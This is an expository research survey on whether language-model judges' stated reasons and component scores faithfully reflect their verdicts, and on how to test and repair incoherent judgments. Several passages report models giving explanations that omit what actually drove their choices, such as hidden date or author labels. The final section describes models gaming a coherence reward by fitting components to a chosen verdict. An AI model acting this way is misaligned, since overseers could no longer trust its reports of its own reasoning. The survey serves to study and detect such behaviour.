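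In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for the separate scoring criteria inside 25 small open models that scored English test answers by college students in Taiwan. Another model rewrote strong answers to be weak on one criterion each, such as grammar, and two trained raters checked the rewrites. A scoring model's "direction" for grammar is the average difference in its internal activity between the original answers and the weak-grammar versions. Pushing the activity along that direction changes the score.

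For longer answers, the criteria had partly separate directions, so the models contained distinct information about them. But when an answer had weak grammar, pushing along the grammar direction affected the score only about 2% more than pushing along the direction for a different criterion. There was no detectable advantage in any of the ten comparisons that could be tested reliably. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so chat models may behave differently.

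### Do models name the attribute that decided?

A model can also state its reasons by naming what mattered most. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options and name the most important attribute. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. Four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, made choices about drugs, policies and software.

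For each model and subject, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute. If safety has a weight of 0.9 and option A is two levels safer, safety adds 1.8 to the log-odds of choosing A. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice counts as decisive.

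The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the regression's decisive attribute matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the wrong predictions, because the regression's decisive attribute then favors the wrong option, while the model normally names an attribute that favors the option it chose. If the attributes never match when the prediction is wrong, they match in 61.0/80.4, or 76%, of the cases where it is right.

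Cases where the two largest contributions were close in size explain some of the remaining disagreement. When Freedman and Toni took the actual choice as given, the model and the regression disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where those contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

However, even 76% isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge, because often only one or two attributes favor the chosen option. Suppose the ratings were drawn evenly at random and a model named any attribute that favored its choice. It would match the decisive attribute 59% of the time if it always chose the option that was ahead on more attributes, and 77% of the time if its choice didn't depend on how many attributes favored each option.

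The control questions replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and it was decisive in the regressions in at most 1.6%. The stated reasons are therefore not arbitrary, but a model could guess that symmetrical packaging doesn't help patients without any insight into its own choices.

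Hiding information gives more direct evidence about faithfulness. In three combinations of model and subject, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases where the attribute the model named was not the one with the largest fitted contribution to its choice.

| Intervention | Choice changed, fitted attribute | Choice changed, named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the attribute's ratings | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set both options to medium | 59.6% | 30.6% |

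Some of these changes would have happened by chance, since the models' choices varied between calls. But chance should affect both columns about equally, so the fitted weights identified an influential attribute more often than the models did.

### Models that report their own weights

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favorable to self-report. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each choosing one kind of thing, such as a condo. Five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, determined each character's choices. The training examples showed the choices without the weights. They then fitted weights to each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

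| Correlation of reported with fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row compares the original models' reports with the weights the trained models used. Those correlations are close to zero, so common sense about what people want can't explain the later ones. The training on reports carried over to characters whose weights it hadn't included. It also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

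These correlations don't require precise knowledge of the weights, though. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that identifies only whether each attribute counts for or against an option will reach a correlation of 0.54 if it is right 81% of the time, and 0.75 if it is right 93% of the time. The help-desk judge's four criteria all count in a reply's favor, so their direction wouldn't show which one mattered most.

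Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way. The models may again have relied on common sense to describe the preferences that nobody instilled. A model can use the same general knowledge to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to say what he would care about in a cereal. The results show that self-reports can be informative and that training can improve them, but don't justify accepting an untrained judge's account of how it weighs different factors.

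### Labels that change verdicts but not reasons

Unfaithful reasons are easiest to demonstrate when the researcher knows the real cause. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) added false labels to pairs of texts and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which text was better and why. In one experiment, the labels dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42% when the labels were swapped. With pairs of stories, swapping the labels "human author" and "language model" reduced how often Gemini chose the first story, from 83% to 61%. In their written reasons, the models cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label.

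A follow-up with six judges, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found exceptions. When judging factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Swapping the dates still shifted those judges' choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, so mentioning them didn't prevent the bias. When the two models judged stories, the shifts were nearly as large (31 and 29 points), but Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did so only 5% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift with stories, 71 points, and also never mentioned the dates.

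A 30-point shift means that swapping the labels changed the choice in at least 30% of pairs. The text itself may have decided the others, so a judge with faithful reasons wouldn't need to mention the date every time, but it should do so in roughly 30% of its reasons rather than in none. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, which may explain some of the omissions. All of these judges are models from 2025 or earlier.

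A coherence test could miss this bias entirely. If the 2025 label raises a judge's marks for accuracy and clarity along with its overall mark, the overall mark still follows from those marks, so the gap stays at zero.

### Comparing claimed and actual effects

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

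The method uses a second model to list the facts in a question and rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. The actual effect of a fact is the average, over its rewrites, of

sum over answers of p(after) × ln[p(after)/p(before)]

where p is the probability that the model gives each answer. For the nursing question, the effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The claimed effect is the share of explanations that cite the fact, here zero. Faithfulness is the correlation between actual and claimed effects across all the facts.

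| Model | 30 questions about social bias | 30 medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o's score on the bias questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. Individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

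The oldest model had the highest scores, but that doesn't show that better models give less faithful explanations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that such a correlation depends heavily on how wordy the explanations are. It tested a wider range of models and found that faithfulness improved with size within each family and with performance on the task.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

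*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that existing faithfulness tests measure self-consistency instead. The tests change the question or the written reasoning, then check whether the model's outputs still fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could pass the tests even if unrelated internal processes produced its answer and its explanation. When they ran the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which is hard to explain if the tests all measure one property.

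Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the question contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They don't claim that it measures faithfulness either, though they think it comes closer to doing so.

One answer to this objection is that behavior is enough to test a claim about inputs. Suppose a judge writes that a reply's rudeness lowered its mark. If making the reply polite leaves the mark unchanged, the claim is almost certainly false, whatever happened inside the model. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of such effects. The objection is stronger against claims about internal steps, such as "I scored four criteria and then averaged them", because a judge that never forms separate scores could respond to every change in the reply exactly as an averaging judge would.

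Another response is to create cases where the real reason is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, altered what models treated as true, mainly by putting false facts in the prompt. One altered model treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another as a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "because she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first model. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

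The study tried seven tests on two models and four tasks, and none was clearly better than chance in all eight model-task combinations. The most reliable test rewords part of the written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It favored the faithful explanation more than half the time in all eight, but the margin was statistically significant in only five.

The near-zero scores of two tests are misleading. These tests return only a pass or a fail, so both explanations often get the same result, which the study counts as a failure. Four of the other tests were scored both as pass-or-fail and on a graded scale, and the graded versions did much better. In one of the tasks, the model also didn't reliably adopt the altered facts. These results are a good reason to distrust any single faithfulness score, but faithfulness may still be measurable.

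Asking a model to explain its answers can also make them less accurate, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. The model may therefore give a different verdict when asked for reasons than when not, so a test of those reasons may not apply to a judge that normally returns only a number.

### Editing a component judgment

A checklist records what a model states, not why it stated it, so testing faithfulness requires an intervention, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues. The most direct one is to change a component judgment after the judge has written it, ask for the verdict again, and calculate

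change in overall mark / (weight × change in component mark)

In the help-desk example, lowering politeness from 6 to 2 should lower the average by one point. The judge that averages correctly scores 1, the one that divides by five scores 0.8, and the two unfaithful judges score 0. The tester should also resubmit the original marks unchanged, because asking again may be enough to change the verdict.

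Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a test of this kind on 12 open models, using four tasks in which a fixed rule determines the verdict. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and reports the total score. In another, it traces the variables in a short program and states the program's output. The researchers checked whether the verdict followed from the model's intermediate answers, then edited those answers and checked whether the new verdict followed from the edited answers.

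| Model | Chemistry: follows before the edit | Chemistry: follows before and after | Code: follows before the edit | Code: follows before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 68% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 75% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 64% | 60% | 43% |

A coherence test would use only the "before" columns. By that measure, Qwen3 235B was the most coherent of the 12 models on the code task, yet its output rarely changed to match an edited trace. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models can work out the output from the program itself, without needing the trace. The chemistry score is harder to work out without adding up the rubric items, and on that task the larger models' scores mostly changed to match the edits.

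A model might also be right to ignore an edit if it notices a false step in the trace and reports the program's true output instead. If that were the main reason models ignore edits, they should follow edits that correct an error more often than edits that introduce one. Somov and colleagues found the opposite in most cases. But the comparison is imperfect, because the model had initially got the corrected cases wrong, so they were probably harder.

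Some of the failures were mistakes in applying the rule. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed its intermediate answers to a program that calculated the verdict. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

*A rubric landscape* describes a similar test by Afolabi and colleagues, which deletes the steps of a model's medical reasoning one at a time. A step counts as a cause of the answer only if deleting it changes the answer. The test can miss steps that the model used but could easily reconstruct from the remaining steps.

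### Degrading one trait

Editing a mark shows whether the verdict depends on that mark, while changing the reply shows whether the verdict depends on the trait. For example, a tester could make a polite help-desk reply rude while keeping its information and length the same. If each mark has a weight of 0.25 and the politeness mark falls from 8 to 2 while the other three stay the same, the overall mark should fall by 1.5.

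If the overall mark falls by 4, rudeness affects it in a way that the politeness mark doesn't capture. If the overall mark doesn't fall at all, the judge detected the rudeness but gave it no weight in the overall mark. If the correctness mark also falls, the tester should calculate the implied drop from all the marks that changed, and suspect a halo effect. The tester should check the rewritten reply first, though, because a rude version may also be less clear.

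A fall of exactly 1.5 still doesn't show that the judge used its politeness mark, since it could have reacted to the rudeness directly. The tester therefore needs to run the test with an edited mark as well as with an edited reply.

Another test is to keep the reply the same and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with criteria for medical conversations. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. When the verdict stays the same, the judge is probably assessing something else, such as general quality. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the unchanged verdicts may be due to faulty reversals.

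### Reversing the order and planting a verdict

A tester can check whether a judge chooses its marks to fit its verdict by asking for the marks first in one prompt and the verdict first in another, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did this with verdicts and written explanations. If the marks change with the order but the verdict doesn't, the judge is probably fitting the marks to the verdict. If the verdict changes but the marks don't, the verdict probably depends on whether the judge has already written the marks. If neither changes, the result is hard to interpret for a model that reasons before it replies.

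In a stronger version of the test, the tester starts the judge's reply with a randomly chosen overall mark and has the judge supply the component marks. Because the overall mark was chosen at random, the component marks that follow can't be the reasons for it.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a related design, in which the judge sees a random score that appears to come from an earlier evaluation. In a second condition, the judge sees only a statement that the answer is a revision, to separate the effect of the score from the effect of calling the answer a revision. But the first condition also includes an attempt number, so the two differ in more than the score.

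A cleaner test of the help-desk judge would plant an overall verdict of 4 in half the calls and 8 in the other half, with everything else identical. If the politeness mark averages 5 after a verdict of 4 and 8 after a verdict of 8, changing an arbitrary verdict by four points has moved one of its supposed reasons by three. The judge might not adjust its marks this way when it chooses the verdict itself, but those marks would be poor evidence of how it reached any verdict it gave before them.

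## What to do when the verdict and its parts disagree

The tester has found a gap between the model's overall verdict on the tram line, 0.35, and its implied verdict, 0.21, but the city still wants one number. It could use either verdict, average them, adjust all four of the model's probabilities until they are consistent, or ask a person. The gap doesn't show which option is best. Potash found that larger gaps were associated with larger errors, but the implied verdict was closer to the truth than the overall verdict in slightly under half of all cases.

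The choice between the two verdicts matters only when they lead to different decisions. If the city will start planning at any chance above 10%, both numbers justify planning, but if it requires 30%, only one does. When the decisions differ, the best guide is a set of similar past cases with known outcomes, on which the tester can compare the errors of the two verdicts. Without such cases, the tester has to rely on what studies have found for similar tasks.

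### When the implied verdict is better

The US census divides each tract into block groups, so a tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models to estimate tract and block-group populations in separate calls for 300 tracts around Chicago. The sum of a model's block-group estimates typically differed from its tract estimate by 16% to 27%. The table compares ways of estimating a tract's population on about half of the tracts. An error of 0.18 means a typical estimate is off by a factor of 1.2.

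| Method | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the tract | 0.180 | 0.276 | 0.292 |
| Average 12 answers about the tract | 0.178 | 0.263 | 0.264 |
| Ask for the tract and its block groups in one call | 0.175 | 0.256 | 0.280 |
| Average the tract answer and the block-group sum | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| Use the block-group sum | 0.129 | 0.184 | 0.204 |

Asking about the tract 12 times barely helped, so the extra calls alone don't explain why the sum of the block-group estimates is better. Shah and colleagues explain that the models pull every estimate toward a typical size. The tract's description doesn't include the number of block groups, whereas the sum grows with that number. But multiplying the number of block groups by a fixed figure gave larger errors than the sum for all three models, so the separate estimates also contained information about particular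 places.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, found a similar pattern in estimates about groups of people. They split a population in two and kept splitting the subgroups, asked models about each one, and combined the answers in proportion to subgroup size, following the law of total probability. Leading models often broke this law. When the prompts described particular kinds of people, estimates rebuilt from smaller subgroups were often closer to human data than direct estimates for the whole population. They call this the macro fallacy. It persisted when they split the population differently or changed the estimation task, which suggests that the models contain information about subgroups that their direct estimates don't reflect.

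This works only if the component judgments are estimates. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as each of 100 described people, then counted the answers. They also asked it directly how the population's answers would be distributed. The direct description was much closer to the real survey (a distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the counts, where 0 is a perfect match). The model tended to give the same answer every time it played the same person. If 60% of a group agrees with a statement and the model always answers "agree" for that group, the count records 100%. A tester should therefore ask what share of each subgroup agrees instead of how one member would answer.

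Another approach is to have a program calculate the final verdict from the start. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system called AuditForecast. The model first calculates a base probability, for example from a share's past volatility, then lists recent developments that the calculation leaves out and gives each one an odds multiplier. Suppose the base probability is 0.30, which is odds of 0.43, and the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.8. Multiplying these odds by both multipliers gives final odds of 0.51, or a probability of 0.34.

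With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, while an agent that searched the web, discussed the evidence and then chose a probability scored 0.1342. The two systems also searched differently, so AuditForecast's mechanical combination of factors may not explain the difference. In a narrower test, the score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0815 when the model combined the recorded factors itself, but this is weak evidence because the test covered only 37 events.

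The calculation can also be wrong if its factors overlap or are inaccurate. Counting two reports of the same ceasefire as separate factors, each with a multiplier of 1.5, would wrongly multiply the odds by 2.25. Removing the step that checks for such overlaps worsened the score on the 37 events to 0.0824. On questions about share prices, 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction, but the model overstated their strength much more often than it understated it.

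### When the overall verdict is better

The overall verdict deserves more trust when the components miss much of what matters. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. On some tasks a lawyer scored each answer against an expert's checklist, and on others the lawyer picked the better of two answers at a time.

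When the lawyers compared answers directly, they picked the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while the checklist totals put it ahead only 54.2% of the time. Pooling all the judgments on each task widened the gap. The resulting rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.908 for direct comparisons and 0.150 for checklists. All eight language models that repeated the exercise also did better with direct comparisons.

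Length complicates this result, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. Their preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, which could reflect a bias or the extra analysis in longer answers. The study is therefore better evidence that these checklists worked badly than that the lawyers' overall judgment worked well. It also compared choosing between two answers with scoring one at a time, and choosing may be easier.

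The checklists failed partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. When GPT-5.4 used the checklists, the points it deducted for faults also canceled the extra points that better answers earned, and removing the deductions substantially improved its rankings. A tester should look for problems like these before discarding the implied verdict. With enough labeled cases, the tester can also refit the weights, as *JudgeProfile* did.

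### Averaging the two

If neither verdict is clearly better, averaging lets some of their errors cancel. Suppose the errors are unrelated and average zero, with a standard deviation of s for the better verdict and t for the worse one. The average then has a standard deviation of

√(s² + t²)/2

When a model's overall verdict disagrees with the verdict computed from its component judgments, averaging the two can reduce the error. If their errors are independent, the average has a smaller typical error than the more accurate verdict as long as the other verdict's typical error is less than about 1.73 times as large. If the two are equally accurate, averaging reduces the typical error by 29%. The benefit is smaller when both verdicts share a mistake, such as a misreading of the case.

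In an earlier test on 30 tracts, Shah and colleagues averaged each tract estimate with the sum of the estimates for its block groups. This reduced the typical error by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. For the tram line, averaging the log-odds of 0.35 and 0.21 gives a probability of 0.27. But the three component probabilities still multiply to 0.21, so anyone who also plans to use them needs a method that adjusts them along with the overall probability.

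### Repair by projection

Projection moves a set of probabilities the shortest distance that makes them coherent. Suppose a model gives a 0.40 chance that a contract goes to a local firm, a 0.38 chance that it goes to a foreign firm, and a 0.82 chance that it goes to one or the other. The first two can't both happen, so their probabilities should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.04. The smallest total squared change that closes the gap divides it equally:

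- 0.40 + 0.04/3 = 0.413
- 0.38 + 0.04/3 = 0.393
- 0.82 − 0.04/3 = 0.807

This repair always lowers the total Brier score, meaning the sum of the three squared errors. To see why, treat the three probabilities as the coordinates of a point in space. All the coherent points lie on a flat plane, where the first two coordinates add up to the third. The three possible outcomes, written as (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are on that plane too. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The shortest path from the original forecast to the plane meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem

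(original to outcome)² = (repaired to outcome)² + (original to repaired)²

The last term is 3 × 0.0133² = 0.0005, so the total error falls by that amount whoever wins the contract. For inequalities such as the Fréchet bounds, the angle at the repaired point is at least a right angle, so the total error falls by at least the squared distance moved.

A single answer can still get worse. If the local firm wins, the squared errors are

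| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Local firm wins | 0.3600 | 0.3442 |
| Foreign firm wins | 0.1444 | 0.1547 |
| Either wins | 0.0324 | 0.0374 |
| Total | 0.5368 | 0.5363 |

Two of the three answers, including the overall verdict, are now further from the truth, so the guarantee does not cover the overall verdict on its own. Equal changes also treat all three answers as equally reliable. If the answer about either firm winning has twice the variance of the others across wordings, it makes sense to move it twice as far, which gives 0.41, 0.39 and 0.80. The guarantee then applies to a weighted total of the errors.

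The proof doesn't cover the chain rule, because multiplication makes the set of coherent answers curved. For the tram line, a tester can instead spread the gap evenly on a log scale, multiplying each component by 1.136 and dividing the verdict by the same factor. The components become 0.68, 0.57 and 0.80, and the verdict 0.31. These values are coherent but not guaranteed to be more accurate. Even where the proof does apply, it doesn't show that projection beats other repairs. In the census study, the standard version of projection had larger errors than using the block-group sum.

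### When each part is coherent and the whole is not

Projection is most useful when several models each answer part of a question and none is given the whole question. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models each take a different sector and estimate the chance that the largest American AI startup to go public in 2026 comes from it. Each estimate is reasonable by itself, but the four add up to 2.50 instead of 1. Projection would subtract 0.375 from each, provided none falls below zero.

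In the main experiment, Kotawala took 1,876 sets of linked questions and assigned each question at random to one of four models. Each model's answers to the whole set had already been made coherent by a projection, so any conflict came from mixing models. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of the sets whose probabilities had to add up to 1, and in 33% of the sets about "A and B". With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average distance from coherence was 39% lower on the sets that had to add up to 1, but 98% of those sets were still incoherent.

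Projection improved the Brier score for three of the four kinds of relation and made it slightly worse for "A or B". The improvement is guaranteed only if the outcomes satisfy the rule, and Kotawala attributes the exception to questions whose recorded outcomes didn't. Projecting onto a wrong rule can likewise make good answers worse.

Asking another language model to reconcile the answers brought them much closer to coherence on average but made 7 of 100 sets worse. Projection removed the incoherence completely, in about a millisecond per set. The comparison gives projection an advantage, though, because the projection program received the exact rule, while the language model had to infer it from the questions.

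### Sending the case to a person

Human review is most useful when the gap persists across wordings, the two verdicts lead to different decisions, and past cases don't show which verdict to prefer. The size of the gap helps to choose among these cases. In Kotawala's data, repair did not measurably change the Brier score in the half of cases with the smallest gaps, but lowered it by 0.054 in the quarter with the largest.

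A low threshold can send too many cases to the reviewer. On the 30 census tracts, flagging every gap above 10% caught nine of the ten tracts where Grok 4.7's estimate was more than 20% off. But it flagged about 18 tracts in total, so about half of the reviews would have been unnecessary.

The reviewer should see the conflicting answers and each single change that would reconcile them. For the tram line, one such change is to raise the estimated probability of government funding to 0.83. An official who knows that the government funds about half of such projects can rule that out, even without an opinion on the overall verdict.

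### Coherence as a stand-in for accuracy

If coherent models were reliably more accurate, a tester could use the gap to choose between models when nobody knows the right answers. Across the nine combinations of model and effort setting in the census study, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlation 0.83). This is encouraging, but the pull toward a typical size contributed to both the gaps and the errors.

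Individual answers were less dependable. For one tract, GPT-6.1 Sol's total and its block-group sum differed by only 4%, but both were about 40% too low. Grok's total for the same tract was within 4% of the truth, but its block groups added up to 24% less than that total. Multiplying each area's size by the county's average population density gives estimates that are perfectly coherent but have a typical error of 62%.

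Caspar Oesterheld tested a related kind of consistency on philosophical and other conceptual questions, where correct answers are especially hard to establish. Models rated critiques of arguments, along with 398 reworded versions that should have received the same ratings. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and errors in ranking the critiques was 0.38 excluding one extremely inconsistent model, and 0.19 including it. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

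Oesterheld also varied the prompt and temperature while keeping the model the same, which comes closer to testing whether making a model more consistent would improve it. The correlation was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 for Claude 3 Haiku. Even at 0.24, consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in ranking errors, though noisy measurements probably weakened the correlation.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether ten models apply a concept in the same way when they write an answer and when they later evaluate it. In a clinical test with mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. This may be because a model with a wrong idea of a safe dose will both recommend an unsafe dose and approve it on review. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason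 not to treat a model's approval of its own work as independent evidence. Agreement between repeated answers has the same weakness, since a model can repeat a memorized mistake every time.

### Training for coherence

Developers can also train models to be coherent, since they can check coherence without knowing the correct answers. Andrews and Sarkar discuss training methods that might make forecasts more coherent, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes a training objective based on Dutch books. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), developers increasingly train models for self-consistency, and this can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.

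A model can pass the check by writing components to fit its verdict. If the reward depends only on the gap between the verdict and its components, it doesn't favor the more accurate change. For the tram line, the model earns the full reward whether it lowers its verdict to 0.21 or raises its estimate of the government's chance of paying to 0.83.

Something similar already happens without such training. When Shah and colleagues asked models for estimates for a tract and its block groups in one call, the block-group estimates almost always summed to the tract estimate, because the models chose a total and divided it. Those block-group estimates were never more accurate than an even split of the same total. For GPT-5.4, the typical error was 38.2%, compared with 29.7% when it estimated each block group separately.

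Asking for the parts and the whole in separate calls during training makes it harder for the model to adjust one to match the other, but it could still learn uninformative answers that always fit together. For example, it could give every critique the same rating. Oesterheld's measure guards against this by dividing the inconsistency by how much the model's ratings vary overall, though he notes that a model could then improve its result by giving more extreme ratings.

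A reward for coherence is safer if it also scores the components and the verdict on questions with known answers. The developer should keep some coherence rules out of training and use them only for testing, because a small gap between verdict and components on a rule the model was trained to satisfy is weak evidence that its judgments fit together. If the gap shrinks during training while the components become less accurate, the model has probably learned to adjust its components to match its verdicts.
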